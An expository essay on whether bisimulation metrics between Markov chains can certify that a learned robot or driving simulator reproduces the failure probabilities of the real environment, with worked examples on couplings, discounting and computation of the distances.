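# Can bisimulation metrics certify that a learned simulator preserves the safety properties of the real environment?

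## What it would mean to certify a learned simulator

A learned simulator, or world model, is a program trained on recorded data to predict what follows each action. It stands in for the real environment in tests of robots, vehicles and other automated systems. A bisimulation metric is a distance between two random processes, and a small distance guarantees that many properties have nearly the same probability in both. If engineers could show that the distance between a learned simulator and the real environment is small, the failure rates they measure in the simulator would be close to those in the real environment.

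Engineers use simulators because real tests are slow, costly and sometimes too dangerous to run. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested a two-armed robot's control software inside a video-generating model at Google DeepMind. When the simulated robot was told to grab a red block quickly, its gripper touched a person's hand. The team then staged the scene with real props and saw the same behaviour. A simulator that reveals a real fault is useful even if it is inaccurate in other ways, but a test that finds no fault is evidence of safety only if the simulator would have shown the fault had there been one.

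UN News reported in June 2026 that new UN rules on automated driving require manufacturers to ensure that their virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria. The "Guaranteed Safe AI" proposal (Dalrymple et al., 2024) combines a world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification. The proof is relative to the world model, so if the model is wrong, the system can be unsafe even though the proof is valid. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) observes that the decision to deploy a policy trained in simulation currently rests on unquantified judgment or on real-world trials of a policy that may be unsafe.

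### Environments, policies and chains

The real environment is the process the system under test will face in use, and engineers know it only through the runs they have observed. The policy is the rule the system uses to choose its actions. In a simulated test, the system chooses an action, the simulator predicts the next observation, and the system chooses its next action based on that prediction. One bad prediction can therefore change every later action, and a simulated run may diverge from a real run with the same start.

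The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a finite set of states, an initial state, a set of actions, a labelling that attaches descriptions such as "safe" or "failed" to the states, and a transition function. The transition function gives the probability P(s, a, s′) that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on anything earlier, which is what "Markov" means.

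Take a machine with two states, working and failed, and two actions, normal speed and double speed. Suppose that a working machine fails with probability 0.0001 in a step at normal speed and 0.001 in a step at double speed, and that a failed machine stays failed. The machine has no single failure probability until someone fixes a policy. If the policy is always to run at normal speed, the failure probability per step is 0.0001. If the policy picks double speed at random in a tenth of the steps, it is 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.00019. In general, when a policy π chooses action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the probability of moving from s to s′ is

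P_π(s, s′) = Σₐ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′).

Once the policy is fixed, the description no longer includes actions and becomes a labelled Markov chain, which is a set of labelled states with transition probabilities between them. If the policy uses memory, for instance to run at double speed in every tenth step, the chain's state must include a counter, so the chain has ten working states instead of one.

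The same policy turns the real environment into one Markov chain and the learned simulator into another, and certification has to compare the two. Treating the real environment as a Markov process is an assumption. If a worn bearing makes failure more likely, a state that leaves out the wear does not determine the transition probabilities, and the model needs a richer state. The number of states is another difficulty. Volk and colleagues build the complete process for a children's board game, which has around 22,500 states. A robot world model predicts camera images, and it has too many states to list. Even for small chains, the transition probabilities usually come from experiments and are often approximations, as Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains*.

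### A machine that never fails in simulation

The machine at normal speed shows how a simulator can be wrong even when its builders make no mistakes. The real machine fails with probability 0.0001 per step and stays failed. Engineers record 5,000 steps of its operation and fit a simulator by setting each transition probability to its observed frequency. The probability that the record contains no failure is 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. In that case, the simulator gives failure a probability of 0, and the simulated machine never fails.

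The one-step model error ε is the largest difference between the simulator's and the real environment's probabilities for a single transition. Here ε is 0.0001, which most people who fit models to data would consider very small.

Robot world models have a less extreme form of this fault. *MiraBench* (2026) describes a test in which the instruction specified that a robot fails to lift a milk carton, but the generated video showed a clean lift. It attributes this to training data in which most attempts succeed. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, measured how common this error is. Of 484 action sequences that failed when executed in a conventional robot simulator, a released world model scored 79% above 0.5 on its scale of success. Across these and 1,196 sequences that succeeded, the model's scores separated failures from successes no better than chance. Retraining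 on executed failures and successes lowered the 79% to 30%, but raised false alarms on the successful sequences from about 31% to 38%. The scores are not calibrated probabilities, so these figures do not measure the error in a failure rate, but they show that a released world model can be nearly unable to recognize the failures a safety test is meant to detect.

### Four kinds of safety property

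A quantitative safety property is a statement about how probable or frequent an unsafe event is. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) notes that several technical standards for safety-critical systems rest on "safety integrity levels", which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure. When a chain is fully known, programs called probabilistic model checkers can compute whether it meets such a limit.

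**Failure within k steps** covers only failures that occur in the first k transitions, for example "the machine fails within 1,000 steps with probability at most 0.01". In the model checker PRISM, this property is `P<=0.01 [ F<=1000 "failed" ]`, where F stands for "eventually". PRISM's *The P operator* explains the notation.

**Failure before time t** sets the limit in elapsed time instead of steps. The distinction matters when events come at irregular times, as in a continuous-time Markov chain, where the process stays in each state for a random length of time. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a server whose probability of taking more than one second to respond is at most 0.02.

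**Failure ever** has no deadline. One of PRISM's examples is the probability that an error occurs and nobody ever repairs it.

**Long-run frequency of unsafe states** is the share of time the process spends in unsafe states over a very long run. PRISM's *The S Operator* gives the example of a queue whose long-run probability of being more than 75% full must be below 0.05. This property suits systems that fail and recover. If repairing the machine took 100 steps on average, the machine would be out of order about 1% of the time in the long run, although it would still be certain to fail eventually.

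The table below compares the machine and its simulator when there is no repair. The third row assumes a continuous-time version of the machine that fails at a rate of 0.0001 per minute.

| Property | Real machine | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Failure within 100 steps | 0.00995 | 0 |
| Failure within 1,000 steps | 0.095 | 0 |
| Failure before 24 hours have passed | 0.134 | 0 |
| Failure ever | 1 | 0 |
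| Long-run share of time in the failed state | 1 | 0 |

The probability over k steps is 1 − 0.9999ᵏ, which approaches 1 as k grows. The same model error is therefore harmless over 100 steps, serious over 1,000, and as bad as possible when there is no deadline.

For a Markov decision process, a model checker checks that a probability bound holds for every possible policy by finding the worst one. A test in a learned simulator usually covers a single policy, which is a weaker requirement, and its result depends on which policy the engineers tested.

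### What counts as a certificate

A certificate here is a statement that a property's values in the simulator and in reality differ by at most η. It comes with a list of assumptions and a confidence level 1−α, which means that if the assumptions hold, the method used to produce the certificate gives a false statement with probability at most α over the random draw of the data. For example, if the probability of failure within 1,000 steps is 0.002 in the simulator and the certificate has η = 0.003, then the real probability is at most 0.005, and the machine meets a limit of 0.01.

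According to *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026), the typical way to obtain such a statement is to quantify the discrepancy between simulator and reality and then correct the simulated result for it. A cautious allowance for the discrepancy has the drawback of making η larger. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan of a British research programme on mathematical assurance for AI, Ammann uses "certificate" differently, to mean evidence that a system meets its specification. Such evidence typically relates the system to a mathematical model, and someone still has to relate the model to the world.

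Visual realism is a poor substitute for certification, though developers often offer it as a reason to trust a world model. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (Oefinger, Schäfer et al., 2026) compared two world models for driving and found that the one with better image quality was worse at following its input actions. Two models are a small sample, but there is reason to expect the same result elsewhere, because realism scores compare generated footage with real footage across all actions together, whereas a test's outcome depends on how the simulated world responds to the particular actions the tested policy takes.

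Good average prediction is better evidence. Choromanski and colleagues checked their simulator against more than 1,600 real trials, covering eight versions of the robot's policy and five tasks. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates had a strong linear correlation with the real ones. But the simulated rates were lower than the real ones, and each episode lasted only eight seconds. These limitations are acceptable for picking the best of eight policies but not for checking a safety limit, because a simulator that halved every success rate would keep the ranking and the correlation perfect while being wrong about every policy.

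Averages can also hide errors at the places where failures begin. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that lowered a robot policy's success rate, and tested whether seven world models reproduced the drop. On one set of tasks, 95.2% of the models' responses understated the change in success rate. The reference was a conventional simulator, not a physical robot, so the figure measures how well learned models copy another model. There is little reason to expect them to do better with the real world.

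### The argument and its premises

The case for certifying a learned simulator by means of a bisimulation metric has four premises.

1. A small distance between the simulator and the real environment implies a small difference in the safety property.
2. The available data are enough to bound the distance between this simulator and reality.
3. The bound holds for the policy under test and for the conditions of use.
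4. The bound is smaller than the safety margin, meaning the gap between the value in the simulator and the limit.

If all four are true, a system that passes in the simulator also passes in reality, with confidence 1−α. If any is false, the system may still be safe, but the distance does not prove it.

The first premise is mathematical and can be settled separately for each kind of property. The second is statistical, and there is some reason for pessimism about it. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes current estimates of a world model's error as conservative, and adds that many assume a fixed distribution of data or a fully explored set of states. Oefinger and colleagues call the gap between a generative world model and reality immeasurable, because the model produces futures for which no recording exists. If that is literally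 true, the second premise cannot be established. Their proposed standard is milder, since its top level requires a measured correlation between simulated and real outcomes within a declared range of conditions. Even that would fall short of a certificate, for the reason the halved success rates illustrate.

The third premise is harder to defend whenever the tested policy does something that the recorded policy rarely did. Delgrange imagines a delivery robot in a warehouse whose training data come mostly from the main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that the world model predicts is safe, but the data include none of the forklift traffic there. The machine example has the same problem, because a record made entirely at normal speed contains no information about double speed, where the machine fails ten times as often.

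The fourth premise compares η with the margin, and the machine shows that it can fail even when everyone has reasoned correctly. The simulator gives failure within 1,000 steps a probability of 0, so against a limit of 0.01 the margin is 0.01. The real probability is 0.095. Any true certificate must therefore have an η of at least 0.095, more than nine times the margin, and the engineers cannot count the test as a pass. With a deadline of 100 steps, the real probability is 0.00995, so a true certificate could just fit within the margin. With no deadline, η would have to be 1. Such a bound is called "vacuous" because two probabilities never differ by more than 1, so it excludes nothing.

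## Bisimulation and the distance between two processes

Computer scientists arrived at bisimulation metrics by relaxing an exact equivalence between processes, probabilistic bisimulation.

### Exact equivalence

Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, adapted to labelled processes an idea that probability theorists already used to shrink Markov chains: if several states behave identically, one state can stand for all of them. The definition starts from an equivalence relation, which sorts the states of a chain into classes. The sorting is a probabilistic bisimulation if any two states in the same class

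- carry the same label, and
- have, for every class C, the same total probability of moving into C in one step.

Two states are bisimilar if some probabilistic bisimulation puts them in the same class. To compare two chains, we place them side by side as a single larger chain and check whether their initial states are bisimilar.

A simulator of the machine that fails with probability 0.0001 per step might distinguish a cold machine from a warm one. A cold machine stays cold with probability 0.7999, warms up with probability 0.2 and fails with probability 0.0001. A warm machine stays warm with probability 0.9999 and fails with probability 0.0001. We can group the real working state, the cold state and the warm state into one class, and the two failed states into another. Every state in the working class stays in that class with probability 0.9999 and moves to the failed class with probability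 0.0001. This grouping is therefore a bisimulation, and temperature has no effect on when the machine fails.

If the warm state instead fails with probability 0.00011, it no longer belongs in the same class as the real working state. The cold state also leaves the class, even though its own probabilities have not changed, because it moves to the warm state with probability 0.2.

Fitted models nearly always contain errors of this kind. A simulator that copies observed frequencies from a 5,000-step record gives failure a probability of either 0 or at least 1/5,000 (0.0002). It cannot match the real machine's 0.0001, so it is never bisimilar to that machine. More data do not eliminate the problem. In *Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, van Breugel (2017) imagines a coin that lands heads 485,421 times in a million tosses, which he models with a probability of 0.48. After 100 million tosses,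 he changes the figure to 0.485. The new model is bisimilar neither to the old one nor to a fair coin if heads and tails lead to states with different labels. The bias does not matter if those states behave alike, because bisimilarity depends only on the total probability of moving to each class of equivalent states.

Relaxing bisimulation with a tolerance does not give an equivalence relation, because closeness is not transitive. If two states count as equivalent when their probabilities differ by less than 0.01, then coins with probabilities of 0.500 and 0.508 are equivalent, and so are coins with 0.508 and 0.516, but coins with 0.500 and 0.516 are not. *Metrics for Labeled Markov Systems* (Desharnais, Gupta and colleagues, 1999) credits Jou and Smolka with noticing this problem and concluding that a distance is the right tool.

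### Couplings

The distance depends on couplings. A coupling of two probability distributions μ and ν is a joint distribution ω over pairs of outcomes that leaves each distribution as it was:

Σᵥ ω(u, v) = μ(u) and Σᵤ ω(u, v) = ν(v).

Consider one toss of a fair coin and one toss of a coin that lands tails with probability 5/8. There are many ways to toss them jointly. We could toss them independently, or we could draw a single random number between 0 and 1 and have the fair coin land tails if the number is below 1/2 and the biased coin if it is below 5/8. With the shared number, the coins land differently only when it falls between 1/2 and 5/8.

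| Joint outcome | Independent tosses | Shared random number |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | 3/16 | 3/8 |
| Both tails | 5/16 | 1/2 |
| Fair coin heads, biased coin tails | 5/16 | 1/8 |
| Fair coin tails, biased coin heads | 3/16 | 0 |

In both columns, the fair coin lands tails with probability 1/2 and the biased coin with probability 5/8. The coins disagree with probability 1/2 when tossed independently and 1/8 when tossed using the shared number, which is the lowest probability any coupling of a single toss can achieve.

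One can also read a coupling as a plan for moving probability from one distribution to another, where ω(u, v) is the amount moved from u to v. Deng and Du (2018), in *Logical, Metric, and Algorithmic Characterisations of Probabilistic Bisimulation*, trace the problem of finding the best plan to Gaspard Monge, who in 1781 asked for the best way to shovel a pile of sand into a hole of the same volume. Leonid Kantorovich gave the problem its modern form in the 1940s. Given a distance between each u and v, the distance between the two distributions is the smallest average distance over which any plan moves the probability.

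Couplings give a second definition of bisimulation. Each class has the same probability under two distributions exactly when the distributions have a coupling that puts all its probability on pairs of states from the same class. Deng and Du prove this by constructing the coupling: choose a class C, then choose the two states independently within it, which gives the pair (s, t) the probability μ(s)ν(t)/μ(C). To relax bisimulation, one can let the coupling put some probability on pairs from different classes and penalize it for doing so.

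### The distance as a fixed point

The undiscounted distance d between states s and t is 1 if their labels differ. If their labels are the same, it is the cost of the cheapest coupling of their successors, where the cost of a pair of successors is their own distance:

d(s, t) = min_ω Σ ω(u, v) · d(u, v).

Since d appears on both sides of this equation, we have to solve for it. A solution is called a "fixed point" because applying the right-hand side to it leaves it unchanged.

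For the real machine and the simulator that never fails, let x be the distance between the two working states. The simulated machine always goes on working, so only one coupling exists. With probability 0.9999 both machines work after the next step, and with probability 0.0001 the real one has failed while the simulated one still works. The equation is

x = 0.9999 · x + 0.0001 · 1,

and its only solution is x = 1. The distance is as large as it can be, even though the one-step model error is only 0.0001, because the small chance of disagreement comes round again at every step.

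If the real machine never failed either, the equation would be x = x, which every number solves. The definition therefore takes the least solution, which in this case is 0. *A Complete Quantitative Deduction System for the Bisimilarity Distance on Markov Chains* describes how to approach the least solution from below by setting every distance to 0 and applying the right-hand side repeatedly. For the machine and its simulator, the first application sets the distance between a failed and a working state to 1. The second gives x = 0.0001, the third gives 0.00019999, and after n + 1 applications x is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ. Each application accounts for one more future step.

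As *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses, the cost inside the minimum has to be d itself. With a fixed cost of 0 for equal labels and 1 for different ones, the machine and its simulator would be 0.0001 apart, because the calculation would stop after one step.

Van Breugel gives an example with some costs strictly between 0 and 1. A process tosses a coin. On one outcome it tosses again to decide its final label, and on the other its final label is certain. In one version both tosses are fair, and in the other both have probabilities of 0.48 and 0.52. The two versions are 0.02 apart when both are about to make the final toss, while a process about to make the final toss is 0.5 away from one whose label is certain. The best coupling of the first toss puts probability 0.48 on the 0.02 pair, 0.02 on the 0.5 pair, and 0.5 on a pair that behaves identically. The distance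 between the two versions is therefore 0.48 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.0196.

The distance d is a pseudometric. It is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, so if a learned simulator is within 0.01 of a simplified model and the simplified model is within 0.02 of reality, the simulator is within 0.03 of reality. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can assign distance 0 to two different states, and d does so exactly when they are bisimilar.

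### The chance of ever seeing a difference

Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, explain the distance d as the smallest probability that two states, explored jointly, ever reach a pair with different labels. Choosing a coupling of the next transitions for every pair of states turns the two processes into a single Markov chain on pairs. The probability of ever reaching a disagreement is 1 for a pair that already disagrees. For any other pair, it is the average of that probability over the pair's successors. Choosing the couplings that make this probability smallest gives the fixed-point equation for d. The least solution is the right one because a pair of processes that goes on forever without disagreeing should contribute nothing to the distance.

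In an example from Fatmi and colleagues, one person tosses a fair coin until it lands tails, and another does the same with a coin that lands tails with probability 1/2 + ε. The label of each state is the last result, and both processes start at heads. Take ε = 1/8 and use the shared random number for every toss. With probability 3/8 both coins land heads and the situation repeats itself. With probability 1/2 both land tails, after which the processes never disagree. With probability 1/8 only the biased coin lands tails. The distance x from the starting pair therefore satisfies

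x = 3/8 · x + 1/2 · 0 + 1/8 · 1,

which gives x = 1/5. For a general ε the equation is x = (1/2 − ε) · x + ε, and the distance is ε/(1/2 + ε). It is never more than 2ε, so in this example a small error in the coin does produce a small distance. The machine is different because its opportunities to disagree never run out, whereas the coin tossing soon ends.

Tossing the coins independently would give x = 3/16 · x + 1/2, so x = 8/13, or about 0.62. This is a poor coupling, but 0.62 is still a valid upper bound on the distance. To show that two processes are close, it is enough to find a coupling under which they rarely disagree, without proving that it is the best one.

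The couplings must be built step by step, so the next state of one process may depend on what both have done so far but not on what the other will do later. Calo, Jonsson and colleagues (2024) call such couplings "bicausal" in *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently*. The restriction changes the distance even between the two coins. The biased coin finishes on the first toss with probability 5/8 and the fair coin with probability 1/2, while for every later toss the fair coin has the higher probability of finishing there. Without the restriction, a coupling of whole sequences could make the coins finish on different tosses with probability only 1/8. The bisimulation distance is 1/5, which makes it more cautious than a comparison of complete label sequences.

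### The distance as a difference between formulas

Desharnais and colleagues approached the distance differently, by asking which measurable statement about the future most distinguishes two states. Their logic gives a statement a value between 0 and 1 in each state, rather than making it true or false as ordinary logic does. In the version that van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell use in *Approximating a Behavioural Pseudometric Without Discount for Probabilistic Systems*, with labels added, the main building blocks are as follows.

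| Formula | Value in state s |
|---|---|
| a label, such as tails | 1 if s carries the label, otherwise 0 |
| next φ | the expected value of φ after one transition from s |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two values |
| ¬φ | 1 minus the value of φ |
| φ ⊖ q | the value of φ minus q, or 0 if that is negative |

"Or", written ∨, takes the larger of two values. Writing φ(s) for the value of φ in s, the distance is

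d(s, t) = sup_φ |φ(s) − φ(t)|,

the largest difference over all formulas, or the number the differences approach if no single formula attains it.

In the coin example, the formula φ₁ = next(tails) ⊖ 1/2 measures how far the probability of tails exceeds one half. Its value is 0 for the fair coin and 1/8 for the biased one. Nesting it gives φ₂ = next(tails ∨ φ₁) ⊖ 1/2, whose value is still 0 for the fair coin but 5/8 + 3/8 · 1/8 − 1/2, or about 0.172, for the biased one. Another round of nesting raises the biased coin's value to about 0.189. These values approach 1/5, and Fatmi and colleagues use a logic with a recursion operator in which a single formula has the value 1/5 exactly.

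Each formula gives a lower bound on the distance, and each coupling gives an upper bound. For the coins, the best lower and upper bounds are both 1/5. For the machine, the formula "failed within k steps" has value 0 in the simulator and 1 − 0.9999ᵏ in reality, so the lower bound approaches 1 as k grows.

Formulas such as φ₂ subtract thresholds in the middle of the calculation, so their values are not probabilities of any event. The distance can therefore exceed the largest difference in the probability of any event, as it does for the coins. The formulas do include "failed within k steps" and the probability of ever failing, but the extra sensitivity gives a looser bound for an engineer who cares only about failure probabilities. *Logical Characterization of Bisimulation Metrics* (Castiglioni, Gebler and Tini, 2016) shows that true-or-false formulas can also characterize the distance. It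 describes each process with one formula and then measures the distance between the two formulas.

### From 1990 to the fixed-point definition

Van Breugel and Tang (2018), in *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances*, both credit Giacalone, Jou and Smolka with first observing that tiny changes in probability destroy bisimilarity. Their 1990 paper also proposed replacing the yes-or-no answer with a number. Desharnais, Gupta, Jagadeesan and Panangaden defined this distance using formulas in 1999. One of their motivating examples was a component of a telephone switching system that responded to alarms from another system. The analysts had only a black box for that other system, and could naturally represent it by a random model. Someone testing a robot in a learned simulator is in a similar position.

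Van Breugel and Worrell introduced the use of Kantorovich's transport cost here in 2001, and a year later Desharnais and her colleagues were the first to define such a distance as a least fixed point. In 2005, van Breugel, Hermida, Makkai and Worrell proved that the definitions by formulas and by couplings give the same distances.

Van Breugel and Tang both describe the distances as a robust replacement for bisimilarity. That is fair for processes that soon finish, such as the coin tossing, but the undiscounted distance is not always robust. For the machine, it jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the failure probability is above 0.

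### Discounting

Desharnais and colleagues defined a whole family of distances, with a discount factor that can reduce the weight of later differences. In the discounted distance d_γ, a first disagreement at step k counts γᵏ instead of 1, where γ is a number below 1. The equation gains a single factor:

d_γ(s, t) = γ · min_ω Σ ω(u, v) · d_γ(u, v)

for states with equal labels, and the distance between states with different labels remains 1.

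For the machine with failure probability p = 0.0001 and a simulator that never fails, x = γ · (p + (1 − p) · x), so

x = γp / (1 − γ(1 − p)).

With γ = 0.99 this is 0.000099/0.010099, or about 0.0098. Without a discount it is 1. Discounting barely changes the distance between the coins, because their outcomes differ early if they differ at all.

| Discount factor γ | Machine and simulator | Coins with ε = 1/8 |
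|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0098 | 0.197 |
| 0.999 | 0.091 | 0.1997 |
| 0.9999 | 0.50 | 0.19997 |
| 1 (no discount) | 1 | 0.2 |

The machine and its simulator are the same in every row, but an engineer can give the distance between them nearly any value by choosing the discount factor γ. A reported distance therefore means little without its γ. At γ = 0.99, a disagreement at step 100 has a weight of 0.37, and one at step 1,000 has a weight of about 0.00004. A failure at step 1,000 is still a failure, but it adds almost nothing to the distance.

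The main reason to discount is mathematical, although early events do matter more in some applications. With γ below 1, the equation has exactly one solution, and each application of the right-hand side multiplies the remaining error by at most γ. Distance 0 still means bisimilarity, but discounting changes which processes count as close. Desharnais and colleagues compare a process that continues forever with one that has a probability of 1/n of stopping at each step. As n grows, the discounted distance between them goes to 0, while the undiscounted distance stays at 1 for every n.

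Published distances also follow different conventions. Calo and colleagues add up the differences over all steps, so a disagreement counts for more the longer it lasts, and they multiply each step's difference by 1 − γ to keep the total between 0 and 1. For the machine this again gives 0.0098, since a failed machine stays failed. For the coins at γ = 0.99 the distance drops from 0.197 to about 0.004, because the fair coin usually lands tails soon after the biased one and the disagreement ends. A brief failure followed by a recovery would count just as little, so this convention suits safety poorly if the brief failure is a collision. Some papers leave out the factor 1 − γ, and the machine's distance at γ = 0.99 then becomes 0.98. From here on, d_γ counts the first disagreement and lies between 0 and 1.

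### Computing the distance between known chains

The most direct way to compute the distances is to repeat the iteration that defines the least solution. Each round solves one small transport problem for every pair of states. With γ = 0.99, every distance is correct to within 0.001 after 688 rounds. Without a discount, there is no such guarantee. For the machine, the computed distance takes about 69,000 rounds to reach 0.999. After 100 rounds it is 0.0099 and rises by only 0.0001 per round, so a program that stops when the change per round is small would report a distance about a hundred times too small.

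Van Breugel, Sharma and Worrell showed that one can still approximate the undiscounted distance to any accuracy. They translated the problem into statements about real numbers and applied Alfred Tarski's general procedure for deciding whether such statements are true. Van Breugel's tutorial describes two of the faster methods that followed.

**Linear programming** minimises or maximises a linear expression under linear constraints. Finding the optimal coupling for a single pair of states is a linear program whose unknowns are the entries ω(u, v) and whose constraints fix their row and column sums. In 2012, Chen, van Breugel and Worrell used the ellipsoid method, an algorithm for linear programs, to compute the undiscounted distances for all pairs of states in polynomial time, so the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the chain.

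**Policy iteration** searches over couplings. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary coupling for each pair of states and solves linear equations for the probability that their labels ever disagree. Wherever another coupling would lower the expected distance between the successors, it switches to that coupling and solves again. It can stop at the wrong distances if the bisimilar pairs haven't been identified first. Suppose two identical fair coins are tossed forever, with the last result as the label. If the algorithm starts with independent tosses, the coins are certain to disagree eventually, so every pair of states gets distance 1. Switching to a coupling in which the tosses always match then appears to bring no improvement, because every possible pair of successors also has computed distance 1. The algorithm therefore stops, although the true distance between the coins is 0. Tang and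 van Breugel avoid this by first deciding which pairs are bisimilar and setting their distances to 0. *Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distances for Probabilistic Automata* (2019) extends the description by couplings to processes that also contain choices between actions.

Calo and colleagues use **optimal transport**, the modern theory of Monge's problem, to compute the discounted distance. They solve for a single table that records how often the joint process moves from each pair of states to each possible next pair, with later moves discounted. Linear constraints ensure that the flow into each pair matches the flow out of it, and that each process keeps its own transition probabilities. The distance is the lowest average cost that any such table achieves, so one linear program replaces a long series of transport problems. To solve it quickly, they add a term that favours spread-out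 couplings and adapt Sinkhorn's algorithm, which finds approximate transport plans by rescaling the rows and columns of a matrix. They report that their method is significantly more efficient than the best earlier ones.

Size remains a difficulty. Comparing even the board game of 22,500 states with a simulator of the same size involves about 500 million pairs.

A more basic obstacle is that these algorithms take the transition probabilities of both chains as input. According to *Distances for Markov chains from sample streams* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2025), all earlier methods with guarantees assume full knowledge of the transition dynamics. The paper offers an estimator for the discounted distance that needs only sampled transitions. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (Calo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the estimated distance as a training signal, adjusting a model's parameters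 step by step to bring it closer to a target process. It lists tuning simulators to real trajectories as a possible use.

Computing the distance between a learned simulator and the real environment requires the real environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown. Replacing them with observed frequencies can hide the error that matters for safety. If the 5,000-step record of the machine contains no failure, its frequencies are the same as the simulator's, and an exact algorithm applied to them returns a distance of 0, even though the true undiscounted distance is 1.

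## Which safety properties a small distance bounds

The first premise of the case for certification is that if the true distance between the simulator and the real environment is small, the safety property has nearly the same value in both. Whether this is true depends on the property and on whether the distance discounts the future.

### The coupling argument

For any event defined on the labels, the undiscounted distance d between two processes bounds the difference in the event's probability. Chen, van Breugel and Worrell (2012) derive this in *On the Complexity of Computing Probabilistic Bisimilarity* from the fact that d is the smallest probability, over step-by-step couplings of the two processes, that their labels ever differ.

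A coupling is a way to run the simulator and the real environment jointly that leaves the probabilities of each process unchanged. Let X and Y be the label sequences that the simulator and the real environment, respectively, produce under some coupling, and let A be any event on label sequences, such as "the label *failed* appears at some point".

1. If X belongs to A and Y does not, the two sequences must differ somewhere. Hence P(X ∈ A) − P(Y ∈ A) ≤ P(X ∈ A and Y ∉ A) ≤ P(X ≠ Y).
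2. Exchanging X and Y gives the same limit on P(Y ∈ A) − P(X ∈ A).
3. P(X ≠ Y) is the probability that the joint run ever reaches a pair of states with different labels. The inequality holds for every coupling, so it holds for the one that makes this probability smallest, and the smallest value is d.

Therefore

|P(X ∈ A) − P(Y ∈ A)| ≤ d.

The proof works for any event A, so the same bound applies to failure within 1,000 steps, failure at any time, an error that nobody repairs, and any event a tester thinks of later. If every step lasts the same length of time, the bound also applies to failure before time t.

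The bound on "failure ever" is informative when the process eventually stops being at risk. Suppose the machine from the earlier examples has a job to do. In each step it finishes the job with probability 0.01, after which it can no longer fail, and it fails with probability 0.0001. The simulator has the same chance of finishing but never fails. Under the best coupling the two machines finish together, so the distance x satisfies

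x = 0.9899 · x + 0.0001,

which gives x = 0.0099. The real machine's probability of ever failing is also 0.0099, so here the bound is exact. Without the job, the distance was 1.

### Long-run averages

The argument extends from events to costs. Suppose each label has a cost between 0 and 1, and each run is scored by its average cost per step over infinitely many steps. (In a finite Markov chain this average converges with probability 1, though the limit may differ from run to run.) The averages for X and Y are equal if the two sequences are the same and differ by at most 1 otherwise, so the expected averages differ by at most P(X ≠ Y), which is d under the best coupling. If unsafe labels have cost 1 and all others have cost 0, the average is the long-run share of time in unsafe states.

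The same reasoning works for any quantity that depends only on the label sequence and lies between 0 and 1. If the quantity lies between 0 and M, the bound is M · d.

For long-run averages the bound can be very loose, because it treats a single disagreement as if it changed the whole average. If engineers repair the machine after each failure, it may be out of order only 1% of the time, but its distance from a simulator that never fails is still 1, because the machine is certain to fail eventually.

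All of this requires labels that can match exactly, but positions and speeds in a simulated run will practically never equal the real ones. Tkachev and Abate (2014), in *On approximation metrics for linear temporal model-checking of stochastic systems*, describe a version with a tolerance. If some coupling keeps the two trajectories within a distance r of each other, except with probability β, then the real probability of a collision is at most the simulated probability of coming within r of a collision, plus β. The test has to count near misses as failures, which seems an acceptable drawback. They also warn that leaving the choice of coupling implicit may give needlessly conservative results. For example, two systems disturbed by random noise may stay close if the coupling gives both the same noise, but drift apart if it draws the noise independently.

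### Total variation distance

The total variation distance between two processes is the largest difference in the probability of any event on their label sequences. It is never larger than the bisimulation distance d, because d bounds the difference for every event. For the two coins, one fair and one with a 5/8 chance of tails, the total variation distance is 1/8, attained by the event "tails on the first toss", and the bisimulation distance is 1/5.

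The gap comes from which couplings are allowed. The total variation distance is also the smallest probability that X and Y differ, but over all couplings of whole sequences, not only the step-by-step ones. *Converging from Branching to Linear Metrics on Markov Chains* (Bacci, Bacci and colleagues, 2015) uses this classical result.

The difference can be large. Suppose a simulated machine receives a part that is cracked or sound with equal probability. One step later, a cracked part fails and a sound part finishes its job. The labels do not record the crack, so the machine shows "working" in the first two steps. In the real environment, all parts are alike, and each fails with probability 1/2 at the last step. Both processes produce "working, working, failed" half the time and "working, working, finished" half the time, so every event has the same probability in both and the total variation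 distance is 0.

To compute the bisimulation distance, we have to match the middle states. A cracked part always fails, while a real part fails with probability 1/2, so any coupling of their last steps disagrees with probability 1/2. A sound part never fails, so its coupling with a real part also disagrees with probability 1/2. The distance between the two processes is therefore 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/2, although no test that records only labels can distinguish them.

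Banse, Abate and Jungers (2025), in *Comparing Labeled Markov Chains*, criticise bisimulation metrics for penalising systems with identical label sequences. Their example compares a learned driving policy with a human expert's. The criticism is right for a failure probability under a fixed policy, which depends only on the labels. But the two systems behave differently if the engineers add an inspection after the part arrives. In the simulator, inspection can find every cracked part and prevent every failure. In reality, there are no cracks to find at that stage, so half the parts still fail. The distance of 1/2 reflects a real difference in when the outcome is settled, which matters if someone can intervene between those two times.

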